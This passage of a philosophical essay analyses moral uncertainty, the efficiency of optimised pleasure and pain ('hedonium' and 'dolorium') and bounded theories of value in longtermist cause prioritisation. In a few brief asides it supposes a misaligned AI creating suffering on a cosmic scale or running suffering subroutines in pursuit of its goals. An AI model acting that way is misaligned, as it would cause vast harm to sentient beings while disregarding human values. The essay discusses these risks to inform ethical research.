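Tomasik thinks the puzzle has a solution if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose you measure pleasure by how often neurons fire in certain hedonic hotspots. A minute of a human's pleasure comes to 1 unit, while two elephants' pleasure is equally likely to come to 0.5 or 2. The expected value for the elephants is 1.25, so creating two happy elephants is better than creating one happy human. The argument can't be reversed to favor the human, because the unit is the same in both cases.

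If the uncertainty is about what matters morally, Tomasik thinks there is no solution. As with a person's preferences, multiplying all of a moral view's numbers by 1,000 leaves its advice unchanged. In the elephant case, the expected value is initially 1 for helping the human and 1.25 for helping the elephants. Multiplying the numbers of the view that favours the human by 1,000 changes these values to 500.5 and 251, which reverses the ranking. Tomasik thinks there is no fact about which scale is correct.

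Uncertainty about *k* includes both kinds. How much processing a feeling needs is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it yet. But two people could agree on every physical detail of an optimized system and still disagree about whether to measure its pain by the share of the mind it occupies or by the number of levels the mind can distinguish. That disagreement is also factual if one of the measures is correct. But if each measure only expresses what someone cares about, averaging the two people's estimates of *k* is like averaging the two views about elephants.

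People's own feelings might provide a common unit. Someone could count the pain of stubbing their toe as 1 and treat every other pain as an unknown multiple of it. Uncertainty about the right theory of pain then becomes uncertainty about how pains in other minds compare with one the person has felt. An alien could do the same with an injury of its own, and the two could convert their units if they knew how the two pains compared.

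Since human pains are incidental, this seems to favour averaging *k* itself, which gave 5,000. But *k* concerns welfare per unit of computation, and nobody knows exactly how much computation a human brain does. Many incidental feelings might also occur in digital systems quite unlike people. Fixing the toe as a unit removes one source of confusion, but the amount of incidental welfare remains uncertain.

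*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* accepts that Tomasik's argument rules out some ways of averaging across theories, but denies that it undermines Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights Project, which compares the welfare of different species. Whether the argument undermines an estimate of *k* will likewise depend on the method used to make the estimate.

To handle moral uncertainty, Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in his own mind, where each moral view has a faction and the factions bargain over resources instead of agreeing on a single set of numbers. He also considers the *zero-one rule*, which sets the worst possible outcome at 0 and the best at 1 for every view. In the elephant case, this rule makes helping the human and helping the elephants equally good. But he rejects it in general, partly because it would favour selfishness. A person can improve their own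 welfare by a given fraction of its possible range much more easily than they can do the same for all animals.

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, faced the same difficulty when dividing a grantmaker's budget. A chicken has at least 1 per cent of a human's moral weight under one view and none under another. If value is measured in improved human lives, even a 10 per cent chance that the first view is right gives each chicken an expected weight of at least 0.1 per cent, which is enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. If value is measured in improved chicken lives, a human is worth an astronomical number of chickens under the second view, so even a 10 per cent chance that it is right is enough to put humans first.

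Karnofsky finds the first calculation more intuitive, because more value seems to be at stake in the world on the view that includes animals. But he knows of no principle for choosing between the two calculations. He proposes dividing the money into "buckets" and spending each according to one view. A bucket's size can depend on how plausible the view is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what deals people would make if each held a different view. For example, people who prioritize the far future might agree to take less money if the risk of civilization collapsing turned out to be low.

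The same approach could divide effort between the possibility that *k* is high and the possibility that it is low. One group would try to influence which optimized systems people build, and another would try to improve ordinary sentient systems. The first group might agree to give up some of its budget if nobody seemed likely to build optimized systems. Dividing the money makes sense if the two groups disagree about values. If they disagree only about facts and measure value in the same unit, spending it all on the option with the higher expected value may do more good in expectation.

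### Sentient tools and optimized minds

The clearest argument that optimized welfare will matter most comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They imagine that powerful future agents create sentient "tools", such as robots, farmed animals, or simulated minds for research and entertainment. These tools would probably outnumber the agents, but the agents would design them to do a job, so any happiness or suffering would be a side effect. The agents might also create minds specifically to feel bliss or agony. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such minds to produce far more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than the tools, and so to determine most of the future's expected value.

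They support a high efficiency gain with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, only some of that goes to conscious experience, and only some conscious experience is at its peak. If a tenth of the brain's energy goes to conscious experience and a person spends a hundredth of the time at the peak, then only 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one five-thousandth, of the body's energy goes to peak experience.

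*k* is about 90, not 5,000, if the brain's energy use is proportional to its computation and ordinary experience is a tenth as intense as the peak. The factor of 5 for the rest of the body drops out because muscles and digestion do no computation. Staying at the peak multiplies the person's average intensity by about 9, not 100, because that average is already about 11 per cent of the peak. The gain is still large, but it depends on the invented fractions and on whether the conscious part of the brain can work without the rest.

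Brauner and Grosse-Holz are also optimistic about which feelings future agents would optimize. They argue that these agents might care about what we would value after careful reflection, or about something unrelated, but would rarely want the exact opposite. For example, an AI built only to make paperclips would have no particular reason to prevent happiness. In a rough calculation based on what they call wild guesses, they assume that future agents devote 40 times as many resources to things we would value as to things we would find bad.

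If all of that money went to hedonium and dolorium, and the two were equally efficient, there would be 40 times as much optimized pleasure as optimized pain. The optimized part of the future would still be bad overall if pain deserved more than 40 times the weight of pleasure, or if they deserved equal weight but dolorium were more than 40 times as efficient as hedonium. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they are quite uncertain about both the weights and the efficiencies. They also mention that someone might create suffering minds to blackmail people who care about those minds, though they expect such schemes to use few resources.

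If Shulman's thesis that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient is right, the balance of optimized welfare would depend on how much computation goes to each. But the thesis is not evidence that anyone will build optimized systems.

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) focuses mainly on incidental suffering. An AI might use suffering subroutines, parts of a larger program that suffer while doing something useful, throughout vast computers built around stars. Tomasik fears that profit and power would take precedence over pity. He estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that human or post-human space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. In terms of *R*, he worries that *t* will be enormous and that *q* will not be tiny.

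His estimate covers only suffering, not happiness, so it and Brauner and Grosse-Holz's view could both be right. Suppose space colonization produces 1,000 units of optimized pleasure and 10 units of incidental pain, and prevents 1 unit of pain that would otherwise have occurred. *R* is 100 and pleasure greatly exceeds pain, but total suffering rises by 9 units. Whether this future is better than an empty one depends on how far happiness can make up for suffering.

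They also have different kinds of future in mind. If the agents in control are indifferent to other minds' welfare, *s* may be zero, meaning all the welfare is incidental. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that people or a misaligned AI could create suffering on a cosmic scale by colonizing space, and that discussions of humanity's future often consider only extinction and utopia. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think futures with indifferent agents would be closer to neutral than futures with benevolent agents. That is plausible if *k* is large, because only benevolent agents would use the efficiency gain on a large scale. If *k* is close to 1, a future full of sentient tools that suffer could be as bad as a benevolent future of the same size is good.

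It is also uncertain whether incidental welfare would be positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a simple model in which today's mixture of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreads into space. Total welfare is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because this gives more weight to the vast numbers of small wild animals. However, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that the makers of digital tools could remove most of the tools' suffering without losing much productivity, so even slight concern for the tools' welfare might make a large difference.

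Many people care deeply about space colonization, so Tomasik proposes that those who want to reduce suffering let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than try to stop it. The deal could cover dolorium as well as suffering subroutines, and the two sides would not have to agree on *k* first.

### How value might grow with resources

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how difficult it is to achieve a "mostly great" future, meaning one at least half as good as the best feasible future. If value grows in proportion to resources, scale alone makes this hard. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

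Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all other uses. If value is additive across space and time, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future would repeat it as often as possible. They suggest this arrangement might be anything from a planet with a long history to a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In the second case, the best future would be full of something like hedonium.

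In this simple model, the best possible future would use every unit of computation for optimized pleasure, for a total of *k*. If incidental welfare is all positive, a future with an optimized share *s* reaches this fraction of the maximum:

s + (1 − s)q / k.

With *k* at 10,000, *q* at 1 and no hedonium, a universe full of ordinary happy minds reaches 0.01 per cent of the maximum. Giving 1 per cent of the computation to hedonium makes optimized pleasure about 100 times as large as incidental pleasure, but the total is still about 1 per cent of the maximum. For the future to be mostly great, almost half the computation would have to go to hedonium. If *k* were only 1.5, ordinary minds would reach two-thirds of the maximum without any hedonium.

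Moorhouse and MacAskill support the large gap with the same survey of people's top experiences that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy used. They also cite Dostoevsky's remark that his bliss was worth years of life, though they think it was probably hyperbole. Both are evidence about how much human experiences differ, but not about how much value a unit of computation can produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that wealth, city sizes and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes have heavy-tailed distributions. Those examples make a wide gap more plausible, though none involves an optimized feeling. Another Forethought essay finds the case for such a gap inadequate.

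They add that someone who is unsure whether value per resource is heavy-tailed should still expect it to be, because the possibility of very high values dominates the average. This argument holds if every possibility uses the same unit of value. If the uncertainty is about how to measure value, the two-envelopes problem arises, because a different unit could make the less extreme possibility dominate.

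### Whether moral weight is proportional to intensity

In *R*, one pain of intensity 1,000 counts as much as a thousand pains of intensity 1. A moral theory might give it more or less weight, and how much that would change *R* depends on how a designer achieves the efficiency gain.

Suppose an ordinary mind produces a pain of intensity 1. With the same computation, one design produces a single pain of intensity 1,000, and another produces a thousand pains of intensity 1. Both have a *k* of 1,000. If moral weight is intensity to the power 1.5, the first design's output counts about 31,600 times as much as the ordinary pain. If moral weight is the square root of intensity, it counts about 32 times as much. The second design's output counts 1,000 times as much in either case.

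Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that many people think preventing suffering becomes more important the worse the suffering gets. Some would add a threshold above which pain counts for much more. These views need not increase the weight of optimized suffering relative to incidental suffering. Suppose the pain in an ordinary mind has an intensity of 1 except for one second in every 10,000, when it reaches 1,000. The extreme seconds make up about 9 per cent of the total pain. If pain above 500 counts a hundred times as much, they make up about 91 per cent of its moral weight, and the ordinary mind's total pain counts ten times as much as before. A dolorium machine with a *k* of 10 that produced only mild aches would then be no worse per unit of computation than the ordinary mind.

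Other people think no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, considers whether someone would accept the worst conceivable torture in exchange for an arbitrarily large amount of happiness, and whether a perfectly rational, self-interested hedonist would. If no amount of happiness could make up for the torture, producing happiness more efficiently with hedonium couldn't either. The most important question would then be whether anything suffers that intensely, which could happen incidentally as well as in dolorium.

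Bounded theories of value, on which the goodness of an outcome can't exceed some maximum, make *k* matter less for pleasure. Suppose a total amount of pleasure *W* has a value of *W*/(*W* + 1), which can never exceed 1. A civilization with 1 unit of incidental pleasure then has a value of 0.5. Converting it into hedonium with a *k* of 10,000 would produce 10,000 times as much pleasure but only about double the value, to 0.9999.

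That result depends on what the maximum applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a maximum for the whole universe makes little practical difference, because the universe is probably so large, and may contain so many other civilizations, that everything humanity does adds only a tiny amount to the total. Value rises almost in a straight line over such a small part of the curve. The example above works only if the maximum applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach it.

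Even then, small amounts of suffering could matter a great deal. One such theory limits the total value of the good things in a future, sets an equal limit on the total disvalue of the bad things, and adds the two. Suppose a flourishing society around a single star is halfway to the limit on goodness. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bad things is halfway to the limit on badness. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilization around 10²² stars that uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. It reaches nearly the maximum goodness, but the bad things subtract at least half of that maximum, so the future is not mostly great.

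Dolorium would lower that threshold further. If it produces 10,000 times as much suffering per unit of resources as the bad things in their example, one part in 10²⁶ would be enough. So a limit on value can make additional hedonium almost worthless while a tiny share of dolorium still removes half the value of the future.

A theory that subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the limit is more forgiving, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it can give too much importance to tiny changes. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a larger number of galaxies of happiness. Adding one happy society around a single star could then raise the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. They also doubt that badness has a limit on either theory, because in a world already close to such a limit, a small amount of good could justify adding any amount of suffering.

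Someone unsure whether value is bounded can't avoid the problem by averaging the theories, because the result depends on which outcomes are given the same value on every theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three equally likely theories, each of which sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A flourishing society confined to the solar system is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on each of the two bounded ones. The average is about 0.53, which makes the society seem more than half as good as the best future. But if every theory instead sets the society's value at 1, the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded theory and 1.25 on each of the others. The average is then about 3,300, which makes the society seem only 0.03 per cent as good as the best future.

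Moorhouse and MacAskill reject scales that depend on the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On such a scale, that discovery should have cut the unbounded theory's influence on everyday decisions to less than a billionth of what it was, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. They think better methods give the unbounded theory more influence over choices between good futures, which would make a high *k* matter more. But they draw no strong conclusion, because plausible methods give different answers about which options are best. If Tomasik is right, no further facts about minds or the universe would show which method is correct.
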